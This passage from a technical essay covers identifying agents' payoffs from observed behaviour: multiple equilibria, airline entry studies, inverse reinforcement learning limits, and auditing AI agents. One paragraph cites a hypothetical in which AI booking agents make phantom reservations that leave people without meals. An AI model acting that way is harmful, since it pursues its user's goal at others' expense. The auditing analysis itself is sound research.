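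In the middle cell, the market is profitable for one firm but not for two, and the model doesn't determine which firm enters. Firm 1 is the only entrant in 5/16 of all markets if firm 2 enters all of these contested markets, and in 6/16 if firm 1 enters them all. The model is consistent with any fraction in that range.

A standard statistical model assigns each outcome a single probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. If an analyst counted the contested markets toward both firms here, the total would be 17/16. *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria* (Tamer, 2003) calls this kind of model incomplete because it predicts more than one outcome under some conditions.

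### Inferring the cost of competition

Suppose firm 1 enters every contested market. A long record would show firm 1 alone in 6/16 of markets, firm 2 alone in 5/16, both in 1/16 and neither in 4/16. An analyst knows how the shocks are distributed but must estimate how much a rival's entry costs each firm. The true cost is 0.5 for both, but the analyst's estimate depends on how they deal with selection.

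| Approach | Cost of competition to firm 1 | Cost of competition to firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the firms split contested markets evenly | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Assume competition costs both firms the same, and count entrants | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Leave selection open | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.67 |

The first approach assumes a selection rule. If the analyst assumes that the firms split contested markets evenly, the only explanation left for firm 1's more frequent entry is that competition hurts it less, so the analyst mistakes a convention for a difference in payoffs. Some selection rules have better support. De Paula cites research on households suggesting that couples avoid inefficient equilibria, meaning those where another outcome would make one partner better off without making the other worse off. That rule wouldn't help here, because each firm does better in a different equilibrium of a contested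 market.

The second approach uses the number of entrants, which selection doesn't affect because a contested market has one entrant whichever firm enters. If competition costs each firm d, both firms enter in (1 − d)²/4 of markets. Setting this equal to 1/16 gives d = 0.5. Bresnahan and Reiss used the number of entrants in this way to study car dealers. In this example, however, the method depends on competition costing both firms the same amount. If firm 2 entered every contested market, firms with costs of 0.25 and 0.67 could produce the same record, and the count would still give 0.5.

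The third approach lets the two costs differ and makes no assumption about who enters contested markets. If the costs are d₁ and d₂, then (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) must equal 1/4 to match the share of markets with two entrants. The share in which firm 1 enters alone must also be between the model's lower and upper limits for that pair of costs. The pairs (d₁, d₂) that meet both conditions form a curve from (0.25, 0.67) to (0.5, 0.5). The true pair is at one end of the curve because firm 1 enters every contested market.

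Econometricians call such conditions moment inequalities. Each one requires an observed average, such as the share of markets that firm 1 enters alone, to stay within limits that depend on the unknown payoffs. The identified set contains all the payoffs that satisfy every inequality.

### Airlines

In *Market Structure and Multiple Equilibria in Airline Markets*, Ciliberto and Tamer (2009) applied the third approach to 2001 data on 2,742 US routes. They modeled American, Delta, United and Southwest as separate players, and treated medium-sized airlines as a fifth player and small low-cost carriers as a sixth. Since each player is either present or absent, a route has 64 possible combinations of players. Their procedure tests one candidate set of payoffs at a time.

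1. Draw random profit shocks for every airline on every route.
2. Find the combinations of airlines that are equilibria for each draw.
3. If there is only one equilibrium, count it toward both the lower and the upper limit for that combination. If there are several, count each one toward its upper limit only.
4. Compare the limits with how often each combination occurs in the data, and penalize the candidate for any frequency outside its limits.

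This procedure allows selection rules to differ across routes and to depend on things the analyst never sees. It leaves some information unused, such as the fact that the selection probabilities for a route must add up to one.

The number of entrants can differ between equilibria in this industry, so counting entrants would not have been enough. If one large airline and two small ones are considering a route, the large one may enter alone in one equilibrium and the two small ones may enter together in another. When Ciliberto and Tamer assumed that every airline has the same effect on its competitors, which makes the number of entrants unique, they estimated that distance has a strong positive effect on a route's profitability, between 4.4 and 7.0 on the model's profit scale. When they let the airlines' effects differ, the estimate fell to between 0.1 and 1.0. They also found that small low-cost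 carriers reduced competitors' profits by 14.6 to 19.6 on the same scale, compared with 8.8 to 10.9 for American.

Simulations of the estimated models suggest that multiple equilibria are common. Depending on the version of the model, between 83.7% and 96.9% of routes had several equilibria that differed in which airlines entered. When the model allowed the airlines' effects to differ, slightly more than half the routes also had equilibria with different numbers of entrants. These figures depend on how well the model describes the industry, and its equilibria included the actual combination of airlines on a route in only about a third of cases.

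An identified set can still be precise enough to answer a practical question. When the Wright Amendment restricted flights from Dallas Love Field, Ciliberto and Tamer concluded that repealing the law would increase the number of routes served from that airport. They reached this conclusion without assuming which equilibrium the airlines would play.

### Cases with a predictable rival

An analyst can sometimes avoid the selection problem by looking for cases in which one player's choice is almost certain. Southwest, for example, tended to avoid long routes, so a larger airline deciding whether to enter one could be fairly sure that Southwest would stay out. The analyst can then treat the larger airline's choice as an ordinary single-agent decision. Tamer proved that this approach can determine the payoffs exactly if some factor affects only one firm's profit and takes sufficiently extreme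 values. De Paula points out that the resulting estimates improve more slowly with more data than standard ones do, because few observations are extreme enough to be useful.

### Estimating the selection rule

An analyst can also estimate selection together with the payoffs. An example by the economist Boyan Jovanovic, which de Paula discusses, shows why this is difficult. Two agents each decide whether to act. An agent that acts alone loses an amount equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and if both act, each gains an additional d, which is less than 1. It is always an equilibrium for neither to act. It is also an equilibrium for both to act if each agent's loss is below d, which happens with probability d².

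Suppose both agents are observed acting 16% of the time. If d is 0.4, acting together is an equilibrium 16% of the time, and the agents might act every time it is. If d is 0.8, acting together is an equilibrium 64% of the time, and they might act in only a quarter of those cases. Any d from 0.4 to 1 fits with some selection rule. More observations of the same kind would not help, because a single frequency cannot determine both d and the selection rule. Looking for outcomes that selection doesn't affect would not help either, because only two outcomes occur and selection can decide between them.

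Bajari, Hong and Ryan (2010) make the problem more manageable by observing games under many different conditions and assuming that the players' choice depends on only a few features of each equilibrium. They compute all the equilibria for each candidate set of payoffs and estimate how likely the players are to choose each one. They apply the method to contractors deciding whether to bid on highway projects in California.

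An analyst who has estimated the selection rule can simulate the whole game and predict what would happen under new conditions. But de Paula warns that an error in the assumed form of the rule will probably distort the payoff estimates too, and that computing all the equilibria becomes impractical even with fairly few players and actions. The selection rule may also change when conditions do. The game theorist Roger Myerson argued that anything that draws players' attention to one equilibrium can make them all expect it, and therefore play it. A new policy or a software update could have this effect without changing anyone's payoffs.

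### Using the menu each agent faced

An agent's best response depends on what its rivals do, not on why they do it. Larsen and Zhang (2026), in *A Mechanism Design Approach to Identification and Estimation*, use this to infer values without solving for an equilibrium. They treat each action as an item on a menu. For a buyer, each item is a chance of getting the good and an average payment. The analyst estimates both from past outcomes.

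Suppose that buyers in a negotiation open with a low, middle or high offer. The average payments count failed negotiations as zero.

| Opening offer | Chance of a deal | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 8 |
| Middle | 50% | 23 |
| High | 70% | 35 |

Moving from the low to the middle offer raises the chance of a deal by 0.3 and the average payment by 15, a price of 50 per unit of probability. Moving from the middle to the high offer raises them by 0.2 and 12, a price of 60. A buyer that chooses the middle offer therefore values the good at between 50 and 60. The same calculation put a bidder's value between 2.5 and 6 in the earlier auction example, but here the analyst doesn't need to know anything about the rules of the negotiation.

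The same reasoning gives the limits on w in the prisoner's dilemma. The defector could have 5 for itself and 0 for the other, or 3 for each. It chose the first, which gave it 2 more and the other 3 less, so its w is at most 2/3.

Larsen and Zhang tested the method on simulated bargaining between a buyer and a seller, in a game with infinitely many equilibria. They used only the seller's offer, whether the good sold, and the price. When sellers' values were spread evenly over a range, increasing the number of observations from 4,000 to 40,000 reduced the average squared error from 6.2% to 1.6% of the true variance in values.

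When the analyst knows the rules of the game, the method is less accurate than one that uses them. In simulated first-price auctions with 4,000 observations and evenly spread values, its error was 2.9%, compared with 0.3% for the formula of Guerre and colleagues. It also can't make some predictions, such as what would happen if buyers had to pay a fee for every offer, which would require solving for the equilibrium of the new game.

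In a 2017 version of the paper, Larsen and Zhang applied the method to used-car sales between dealers, where bargaining follows the auction if the highest bid is below the seller's secret reserve price. The values they inferred for sellers were close to limits Larsen had derived from the same data by another method. They estimated that sellers would lose about $390 to $960 per car if they instead faced a single buyer making a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

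### Mixing records from different equilibria

The menu method still requires the data to come from one equilibrium, although the analyst doesn't need to know which one. Suppose all buyers value a good at 60 but trade in two markets with different customs. Buyers know which market they are in, but the analyst doesn't.

| | Low offer | High offer | Buyer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Market with lenient sellers** | 60% chance, average payment 24 | 80% chance, average payment 40 | Low |
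| **Market with tough sellers** | 10% chance, average payment 4 | 50% chance, average payment 25 | High |

Each buyer makes the better choice for its market. But in the combined record, every low offer comes from the lenient market and every high offer from the tough one. High offers therefore appear to reduce the chance of a deal and raise the average payment, which no buyer who values the good would want. The analyst would conclude that half of these buyers are irrational or want something other than the good.

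If the markets differ in a way the analyst can observe, such as location, estimating a separate menu for each market solves the problem. Larsen and Zhang say they don't yet have a solution for cases where selection depends on something the analyst can't observe.

Mixing equilibria can also produce an estimate that looks precise but is wrong. Suppose an analyst combines records from many pairs of agents playing the prisoner's dilemma, all with a w of 0.5. In half the pairs the first agent always cooperates and the second always defects, and in the other half they do the reverse. In the combined record, each agent cooperates half the time. If the analyst assumes that all the pairs play the same equilibrium, it has to be one in which both agents randomize. An agent is willing to randomize only if both actions are equally good, so

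½ × (3 + 3w) + ½ × 5w = ½ × 5 + ½ × (1 + w)

and w is 3/7, or about 0.43. A larger record would make the analyst more confident in this number without making it more accurate. Pairs with any w between 1/4 and 2/3 could have produced the same record.

The record does contain evidence that the agents are not randomizing independently. If they were, both would cooperate in a quarter of rounds, but they never cooperate in the same round. An analyst who uses the frequencies of joint actions, as the BCCE method does, would recover the correct range, 1/4 to 2/3.

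De Paula and Xun Tang turned this kind of warning into a statistical test. They considered games in which each player's private information is unrelated to the other players' once the analyst accounts for observed conditions. If all the records come from one equilibrium, the players' actions are also unrelated given those conditions. A remaining correlation between their actions means that the records come from several equilibria. Its sign also shows whether each player gains more (positive) or less (negative) from an action when the other takes it too.

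Andrew Sweeting used similar reasoning to study when radio stations play commercials. If stations in the same city want to play them at the same time, different cities may settle on different times. Because the cities had reached different equilibria, he could learn more about the stations' incentives than if they had all reached the same one.

The test can be misleading if the players respond to something the analyst doesn't see. Two pricing programs that receive the same demand forecast would set correlated prices even in a single equilibrium. An auditor using the test therefore needs to know what information the agents share.

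Many methods assume that all the data come from one equilibrium. De Paula considers this reasonable when the players come from similar places or cultures and are likely to share conventions. Copies of one model with the same instructions may meet this condition, but a record that combines different models, versions or prompts is less likely to meet it. Even with identical agents, a small change in conditions can move play from one equilibrium to another.

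### Estimating every payoff function that fits

The examples so far have had only one or two unknown numbers. Barbara and colleagues study the case where the analyst knows nothing about the payoffs except that they are between −1 and 1. They estimate the feasible payoff set, which contains every payoff table for which the observed play is an equilibrium. An analyst can narrow this set later by adding assumptions, just as assuming a common w narrowed the range in the prisoner's dilemma.

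The procedure records how often each player uses each action, then keeps all the payoff tables for which those frequencies form an equilibrium. These tables are the solutions to a list of linear inequalities, so a computer can describe the set without testing every table. The estimate has an error of at most ε if every table in the true set is within ε of one in the estimated set, and vice versa.

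Barbara and colleagues calculate how many observations this takes when each player has n actions and the analyst accepts a probability δ of failure (here δ is no longer a discount factor). For exact equilibria, the analyst first has to observe every action that the players use. If the rarest one occurs in 1% of rounds, seeing it at least once with 95% probability takes about 300 rounds. After that, the number of observations needed is proportional to

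(n + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

For approximate equilibria, in which a player may fall short of its best response by up to α on average, the number needed for small errors is proportional to

(n + ln(1/δ)) / (ε² × α)

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many observations, and halving α takes twice as many. Barbara and colleagues prove that no method can improve on these rates in the worst case by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

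A smaller α requires more data because rare actions become more informative. Suppose an agent uses an inferior action in 1% of rounds. If α is 0.05, it doesn't limit how much worse that action could be than the best one, so the action's exact frequency doesn't matter. If α is 0.001, the action can be worse by at most 0.1. If the agent used it in only 0.5% of rounds, that limit would be 0.2, so the analyst has to measure small frequencies accurately.

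These results assume that the players keep to one pair of strategies and choose independently of each other. Given the combined record of the prisoner's dilemma, the procedure would treat the average frequencies as an equilibrium. The agents' true w of 0.5 would then be outside the estimated set unless α were at least 0.125 in that game's units. Barbara and colleagues leave to future work the case of players whose strategies change as they learn.

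### Conventions learned in training

Agents that train together may learn a convention. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the first agent listed in the prompt might defect and the second cooperate. If an objective is a ranking of outcomes, this convention isn't part of it. Both agents rank outcomes by the same formula, and the second cooperates because it expects the first to defect.

A convention like this needs something that distinguishes the agents. Two identical programs that receive identical inputs and don't randomize will always choose the same action, so they can't reach an equilibrium in which only one cooperates. The distinguishing feature could be a name, a position in a list or a separate training history. An auditor can test for a convention by swapping the names or positions. If the agents then exchange roles, the difference in their behavior comes from a convention.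 If the same agent still cooperates, it may be more altruistic, or the convention may depend on something the auditor didn't swap.

The distinction is less clear if the agent cooperates out of habit. If an agent whose w is 0.5 trains with a partner that always defects, training rewards it for cooperating, but it could learn to cooperate only with defectors or with everyone. An agent that cooperates with everyone behaves as if its w were above 2/3, so its behavioral objective includes a concern for others that its training reward did not. A convention has therefore become part of the behavioral objective if the agent would keep following it even when it expected its partner to act differently.

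*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should pay more attention to equilibrium selection, because agents that each pursue a well-specified objective can still settle into a bad equilibrium together. In its hypothetical example, restaurant-booking agents make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people can't get a meal although there are empty tables. The example doesn't show how often such failures happen. But the prisoner's dilemma with a w of 0.5 supports the point, because in that game knowing both agents' objectives isn't enough to predict which one will cooperate while the other defects.

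Trivedi and colleagues suggest that the timing and scale of deployment, or interface design, may influence which equilibrium agents reach. An auditor therefore has reason to record an agent's conventions separately from its inferred payoffs. A software update could change which of two agents cooperates without changing either agent's objectives.

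## What one opponent reveals and what changing the opponent adds

An agent's payoffs can remain largely unknown even when play has settled into one equilibrium and the analyst knows exactly how the agent turns payoffs into choices. The analyst has seen the agent respond to only one opponent, and agents with very different payoffs can respond to that opponent in the same way.

### From choice frequencies to payoff differences

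Under softmax choice, an agent takes better actions more often but not always. Let q(b) be how often the opponent plays b, and let u(a, b) be the agent's payoff from action a when the opponent plays b. The agent's average payoff from a is

U(a) = Σ q(b) × u(a, b)

where the sum runs over the opponent's actions. The agent chooses a with probability

P(a) = e^(λ × U(a)) / Σ e^(λ × U(a′))

where the sum runs over the agent's own actions and λ is the precision, a measure of how closely choices follow payoffs. Assume for now that the analyst knows λ. Dividing P(a) by P(a′) cancels the denominator, and taking logarithms gives

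U(a) − U(a′) = ln[P(a) / P(a′)] / λ

If λ is 1 and the agent picks the first of two actions 73% of the time, the first action is worth about ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1 more to it on average. An agent that always played its best response would reveal only which action it preferred. A softmax agent also reveals the size of the difference through how often it picks the worse action.

This inversion recovers only differences in U, the average payoff against one opponent strategy. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) traces the problem to the fact that payoffs depend on both players' actions, but each player chooses only its own.

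### Three agents that look the same

In the pricing game, suppose that A knows how often B charges 10 and how often it charges 8, but not which price B has picked on a given day. Any of three agents, each with a precision of 1, might be setting A's price:

- An *indifferent* agent gets the same payoff from both prices.
- A *matcher* gets 2 more from charging 10 than from charging 8 when B charges 10, and 2 less when B charges 8.
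- An *avoider* gets 2 less from charging 10 when B charges 10, and 2 more when B charges 8.

| B's prices | Indifferent agent charges 10 | Matcher charges 10 | Avoider charges 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 on half of all days | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 on 60% of days | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Always 10 | 50% | 88% | 12% |
| Always 8 | 50% | 12% | 88% |

When B charges each price half the time, the matcher's gain and loss cancel, since ½ × 2 − ½ × 2 = 0. The avoider's cancel too, so all three agents charge 10 on half the days, and an observer can't tell them apart with any amount of data. Comparing the two sellers' prices day by day doesn't help either, because A chooses without knowing B's price, and so even the matcher matches it only half the time.

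When B always charges 10, the matcher's average payoff difference is 2, so the matcher charges 10 with probability e² / (e² + 1), or 88%. The three agents are then easy to tell apart.

In principle, any change in B's mix would be enough, but a small change gives poor estimates. Suppose the analyst observes the matcher for 1,000 days with B at 50% and another 1,000 with B at 60%, then extrapolates to a rival that always charges 10. The estimated payoff difference of 2 would have a standard error of about 0.4. With 1,000 days against a rival that actually always charges 10, the standard error would be about 0.1. Cao and colleagues similarly warn that when a single agent's rewards are inferred from two environments, small errors in the estimated behavior can become large errors in the rewards if the environments are too alike.

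### The rank condition

An agent with k actions reveals k − 1 payoff differences against each opponent strategy. If the opponent has m actions, predicting the agent's response to every possible strategy requires m × (k − 1) differences. When sellers A and B each have five possible prices, the total is 20. One strategy by B supplies four of these, so the analyst needs to observe A against at least five strategies, such as B charging each of its five prices in turn. Even then, five numbers in A's payoffs remain unknown, one for each of B's prices, because a bonus that depends only on B's price never affects A's choice.

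An analyst who knows something about the form of the payoffs has fewer unknowns to find. Suppose that A cares about both profit and sales, so that its payoff is w₁ × profit + w₂ × units sold. Its cost is 4 and its precision is 1. When B charges 8, A earns 120 more and sells 40 more units by charging 8 instead of 10. If A charges 8 on 77% of days, ln(0.77/0.23) is about 1.2, and so

120 × w₁ + 40 × w₂ = 1.2

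A pure profit seeker with a w₁ of 0.01 fits this equation, and so does a pure volume seeker with a w₂ of 0.03. But when B charges 10, A earns only 60 more by charging 8, while it still sells 40 more units. The profit seeker would then charge 8 on 65% of days, and the volume seeker would still do so on 77%. The second opponent therefore adds a second equation, and the two together determine both weights.

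The general rule is a rank condition. The analyst picks one of the agent's actions as a reference and writes a row for each of the other actions. The row lists how much each feature of the payoff, such as profit or sales, changes on average when the agent switches from the reference action to that action. The rank is the number of rows left after dropping, one at a time, any row that the analyst could build by scaling and adding the remaining ones. The choice frequencies exactly determine the weights if and only if the rank equals the number of weights.

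In the example, the rows are (120, 40) and (60, 40), so the rank is 2. A third price for A would usually have added a second row even against the same opponent. But if the analyst added revenue as a third feature, no opponent's behavior could reveal all three weights, because revenue is always profit plus 4 times units sold, so the rank would stay at 2.

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves the rank condition for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Both players' choices depend on the same payoff table, so an analyst who observes both gets more equations. If the players have m and n actions, there are m + n − 2 equations. With five actions each, that gives 8 equations for 25 payoffs, so the analyst still needs a formula for the payoffs with no more than 8 weights.

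When the rank is too low, Liao and colleagues keep every set of weights that fits the observed frequencies within a tolerance. This set approaches the true set of fitting weights as the data grow, and halving the error takes about four times as many observations. They also discuss choosing the smallest weights that fit, which gives a stable but not necessarily correct answer. For the matcher's 50% record, the smallest payoff differences that fit are zero, so someone using this rule would conclude that the agent is indifferent.

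### What a stag hunt leaves open

Freihaut and Ramponi use a stag hunt to show how little an analyst can learn from one equilibrium. Two hunters each choose stag or hare. In one version, each gets 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare, and 0 if they choose differently. Suppose an analyst sees both always hunt stag and assumes exact best responses. The analyst can conclude only that stag is at least as good as hare when the other hunter chooses stag, and the payoffs when the other chooses hare could be anything.

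Freihaut and Ramponi give two other games that fit. In the first, stag is the better choice whatever the other hunter does. In the second, one hunter hunting stag while the other hunts hare is also an equilibrium. If one hunter switched permanently to hare, the other would switch too in the original game but keep hunting stag in both alternatives.

Softmax play rules these alternatives out if the analyst also knows that the two hunters have the same payoffs. In Freihaut and Ramponi's example, one hunter has a precision of 0.5 and chooses stag 78% of the time, and the other has a precision of 1 and chooses it 89% of the time. Let x be how much better stag is than hare against a stag hunter, and let y be how much better hare is than stag against a hare hunter. The inversion gives one equation for each hunter:

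0.89x − 0.11y = ln(0.78/0.22) / 0.5 ≈ 2.53

0.78x − 0.22y = ln(0.89/0.11) ≈ 2.09

The solution is x ≈ 3 and y ≈ 1, as in the original game. This works because the hunters face different opponents. If they had the same precision and played identically, both would give the same equation.

Another way to identify the payoffs is to assume that they are separable, meaning that each payoff is the sum of one term for the agent's own action and another for its opponent's. Freihaut and Ramponi show that, under this assumption, observed play in a zero-sum game determines the payoffs except for a constant. But the assumption removes much of what makes the situation strategic, because in a single round an agent with separable payoffs prefers the same action whatever its opponent does. This excludes both the matcher and the avoider.

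### Learning enough to plan

An analyst may not need to recover every payoff. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a player who wants to know another's payoffs in order to deal with it well. The setting is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds by softmax choice. The leader infers the follower's payoffs, then picks the strategy that would be best if the inference were right. The leader's loss is how much more it could have earned by planning with the true payoffs. Strategic identifiability is the paper's term for recovering payoffs well enough to keep this loss small.

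This is easier than recovering the payoffs exactly, since the leader can ignore, for example, a bonus that never affects the follower's choice. But it is harder than explaining the follower's past behavior, and Bergerault and colleagues prove that observing responses to a single strategy is sometimes not enough, even with unlimited data.

The matcher and the avoider illustrate their proof. Suppose B is the leader and wants A to charge 10 as often as possible. Against a matcher, B should always charge 10, and A will then do so on 88% of days. Against an avoider, B should always charge 8, which also gets A to charge 10 on 88% of days. If B has only charged each price half the time, it cannot tell which agent it faces. If it chooses the wrong strategy, A charges 10 on 12% of days, and if it keeps the even mix, A does so on 50%. Whatever B does, it falls at least 38 percentage points short of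 the best result against one of the two agents.

Bergerault and colleagues construct such a pair of followers for any strategy the leader might have used. Their version limits the follower's payoffs to between 0 and 1, so the differences are smaller. With a precision of 1, no method can guarantee with probability above one half that the leader comes within 7.7 percentage points of the best result. The theorem shows only that some games have this problem. One leader strategy may be enough when the follower has many actions and its payoffs depend on only a few weights.

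### Choosing the next opponent

A leader that can vary its strategy can also choose the variations it learns most from. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, developed an early method for doing this. They proved that its estimates converge to the true payoffs but gave no guarantee on how many rounds this takes. Bergerault and colleagues provide that guarantee with a four-step method for games in which the number of actions is finite and payoffs are a weighted sum of known features.

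1. In a warm-up phase, the leader plays a spread of strategies calculated in advance and records the follower's responses.
2. It finds the weights that make those responses most likely.
3. It calculates which strategy would produce the most informative response if the estimated weights were right, giving priority to whatever the data have so far left uncertain. It then plays that strategy.
4. It adds the response to the record and repeats the second and third steps.

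The third step uses Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probabilities of the follower's responses change with the weights. When B charges each price half the time, the matcher responds the same way whatever the size of its payoff differences, so the Fisher information is zero.

An opponent that varies its price can be more informative than one that always charges the same price. Suppose the analyst knows that A is a matcher but not how strongly it prefers to match, and the true differences are +6 and −6. If B always charges 10, A charges 10 on 99.8% of days, and it would behave almost identically if the differences were +7 and −7. If B charges 10 on 70% of days, A does so on 92%, and each day provides about five times as much information about the size of the differences. The most informative opponent therefore depends on the payoffs the analyst is trying to learn, which is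 why the method updates its estimate after every round.

Bergerault and colleagues prove that after a long enough warm-up, the leader's loss shrinks as one over the square root of the number of further interactions, apart from logarithmic factors. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. Their hardest example is a game in which the follower reacts to only one of the leader's many actions, so the leader has to spread its tests across all of them to find it.

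The required warm-up grows exponentially with the follower's precision and the size of its payoff weights. A very precise follower almost never takes an unattractive action, so the leader has to wait a long time to learn how unattractive the action is.

Experiments can also lose the leader money, as when a seller charges an unprofitable price to see how its rival reacts. Chen and colleagues offer a second method that weighs the expected information against the leader's own costs. They prove that when both players' costs are quadratic functions of their actions, the leader's strategy eventually approaches the one it would choose if it knew the follower's costs. An auditor in a simulated market doesn't face this trade-off, so it can choose opponents solely for the information they reveal.

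### Patrols and poachers

Bergerault and colleagues tested their method on a simulation of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, based on recorded elephant movements. The leader, a ranger patrol, chose how often to follow each of 23 routes, and the follower, a poacher, then chose one of 23 accessible locations. The poacher's payoff could depend on how well the patrol covered a location, how valuable the animals there were, and the product of the two. The leader had to learn the weights of these three terms from the poacher's choices. The simulated poacher cared about the animals' value and discounted it by up to two thirds where patrols were present.

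Bergerault and colleagues compared the active method with two that chose patrols at random, one drawing a new strategy every round and one keeping its first. Three more methods had a considerable advantage because they learned from a fixed equilibrium of the game that had already been solved for them. Each method learned from up to 1,600 poacher choices, and the results were averaged over 50 runs.

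On the task used in training, where the patrol simply opposed the poacher, the active method was only slightly better than the best fixed-equilibrium method. Its advantage was clearer when the researchers gave the patrol ten new sets of priorities, such as protecting particular areas, and had it plan with the weights it had already learned. Data from a single equilibrium can therefore be good enough for the situation that produced them but inadequate for others.

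The experiment mainly tests how efficiently the methods use data, not the impossibility result. A single patrol strategy gives 22 equations for three weights, so even a fixed strategy would usually determine the weights given enough observations. The formal guarantee also doesn't cover the experiment. Ignoring constants, its formula gives a warm-up of roughly 100,000 rounds for this game. The experiment used 50 rounds or none, and the warm-up made little difference, so the method seems to need much less data than the theory requires. But the simulated poachers followed the assumed choice rule exactly, and the method was given their precision and the features that mattered to them, so real poachers or pricing agents might be much harder to learn about.

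A second test was closer to the impossibility result. The follower had two options and reacted to only one of the leader's actions. It chose its second option 88% of the time against that special action, and half the time against every other action. The leader earned 0.75 from every other action. The special action earned it 1 when the follower chose the second option and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.88. A leader that knew only the follower's usual behavior would expect to earn 0.5 from the special action and would never try it. The active method quickly found that the special action was better. The random methods were much slower, and the gap grew with the number of uninformative actions.

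### Chance and time instead of an opponent

The same kind of ambiguity exists when an agent's results depend on chance instead of an opponent. Suppose a bid wins half the time. An agent that gets 10 from winning and 0 from losing averages 5 per bid, and so does an agent that gets 5 from bidding whether it wins or loses. They behave identically until the odds change. If the bid wins 90% of the time, it is worth 9 to the first agent and still 5 to the second.

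It can also be unclear whether an agent values an action for its immediate payoff or for a later one. Suppose an agent can sell an item today for a payoff of 9 or wait and get 10 tomorrow, and its discount factor is 0.9. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 today, so a softmax agent waits half the time. A second agent that gets 9 immediately from waiting, and nothing tomorrow, would do the same. If the discount factor falls to 0.5 and the precision is 1, waiting is worth only 5 to the first agent, so it waits 2% of the time. The second agent still waits half the time.

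Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for a single softmax agent whose precision and discount factor are known, two reward functions produce the same behavior exactly when they differ in one or both of two ways. One moves reward between chance outcomes without changing the average, and the other moves it between present and future so that the changes cancel out.

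Neither ambiguity causes problems in the original environment, because all the reward functions that fit rank every possible behavior in the same order. If the analyst observes only which actions are optimal, the functions that fit have the same best behavior but usually rank the others differently.

The guarantee does not hold in a new environment. Skalse and Abate show that if the odds or the discount factor change at all, two reward functions that fit the old behavior can disagree as much as possible about the new situation. A tiny change can matter this much because their theorem allows rewards of any size. An agent that gets 1,000 from winning and −990 from losing also averages 5 when it wins half the time, but if its chance of winning rises to 51%, its average jumps to 24.9. An analyst who can limit the size of the rewards can rule out such cases, and small changes in the environment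 then matter less.

Cao and colleagues describe the ambiguity over time in another way. For any assumption about how valuable each situation is to the agent, exactly one reward function fits both the assumption and the observed behavior. They point out that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a popular family of methods, in effect sets all these values equal and so treats the agent as if it cared only about immediate rewards. In the seller example, this would lead to the conclusion that the agent enjoys waiting.

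Observing the seller under both discount factors would settle the question. If waiting brings an immediate reward x and a later reward y, the first agent's choices give x + 0.9y = 9 and x + 0.5y = 5, so y is 10 and x is 0. A known deadline can also reveal the rewards, because an agent with one round left has less future to consider than one with ten. Cao and colleagues prove that the resulting change in behavior identifies the rewards up to a constant, provided that the rewards stay the same over time and the agent's actions lead to sufficiently varied situations.

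### Which unknowns matter for prediction

Whether an ambiguity matters depends on what changes in the new setting. The table omits the overall scale of the payoffs, which an analyst can confuse with the agent's precision.

| What remains unknown | When it is harmless | When it matters |
|---|---|---|
| A constant added to every payoff | The agent has the same options as before | The agent can also leave the game |
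| A bonus that depends only on the opponent's action | The agent cannot influence the opponent | The agent moves first, or its actions affect the opponent's later ones |
| How an average payoff divides among the opponent's actions | The opponent keeps the same strategy | The opponent changes its strategy |
| How an average payoff divides among chance outcomes | The odds stay the same | The odds change |
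| Whether a reward comes now or later | The discount factor and the effects of actions stay the same | Either of them changes |

For example, if a pricing program that benefits from its rival's low prices set its price first, it would have a reason to choose whichever price led the rival to cut its own.

An auditor can predict an agent's responses to some new opponents without recovering the whole payoff table. When an opponent mixes two strategies, the agent's average payoff differences are the weighted averages of its differences against each strategy, with weights equal to how often the opponent plays each one. Suppose an auditor has measured A's payoff difference as +2 against a rival that always charges 10 and −2 against one that always charges 8. Against a third rival that charges 10 on 60% of days and 8 on the rest, the difference is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4. The auditor can then predict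 that A will charge 10 on 60% of days against this third rival, without testing A against it.

This calculation requires A's payoffs to stay the same from one test to the next, just as adding a bidder to an auction must leave the bidders' values unchanged. It also requires A to know how often its rival charges each price. An agent that has to learn this from experience will at first respond to a guess, so the auditor should either tell it the rival's strategy or discard the early rounds. If B introduces a price of 6, the auditor can't predict A's response from the tests against 10 and 8 unless it knows that A's payoff depends only on features such as profit and sales and can calculate those features at the new price.

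## Separating what an agent wants from how well it plays

A seller that charges a low price may want sales, or it may want profit and be bad at finding the most profitable price. The methods so far avoid this problem by assuming a choice rule, such as an exact best response, low regret, or softmax choice with a known precision. When an analyst has to infer the rule along with the payoffs, the same record of behavior fits many more objectives, including opposite ones.

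### Any goal fits if any error is possible

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that behavior alone is not enough to distinguish goals from errors. They wrote about people, but the argument applies to any agent.

1. Behavior comes from a reward function, which ranks outcomes, and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes.
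2. An observer sees only the behavior. Suppose the observer even knows what the agent would do in every possible situation.
3. If the planner can be anything, every reward function fits. For any reward function, some planner turns it into the observed behavior, if only by ignoring the reward and producing that behavior anyway.
4. A preference for simple explanations doesn't single out the true one.

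In the pricing game, for example, a seller with a cost of 4 always charges 8. At least four explanations fit.

| What the seller wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Profit | It picks the best price for its goal |
| Nothing (every outcome is worth zero) | It charges 8 whatever its goal is |
| To charge 8 | It picks the best price for its goal |
| Losses | It picks the worst price for its goal |

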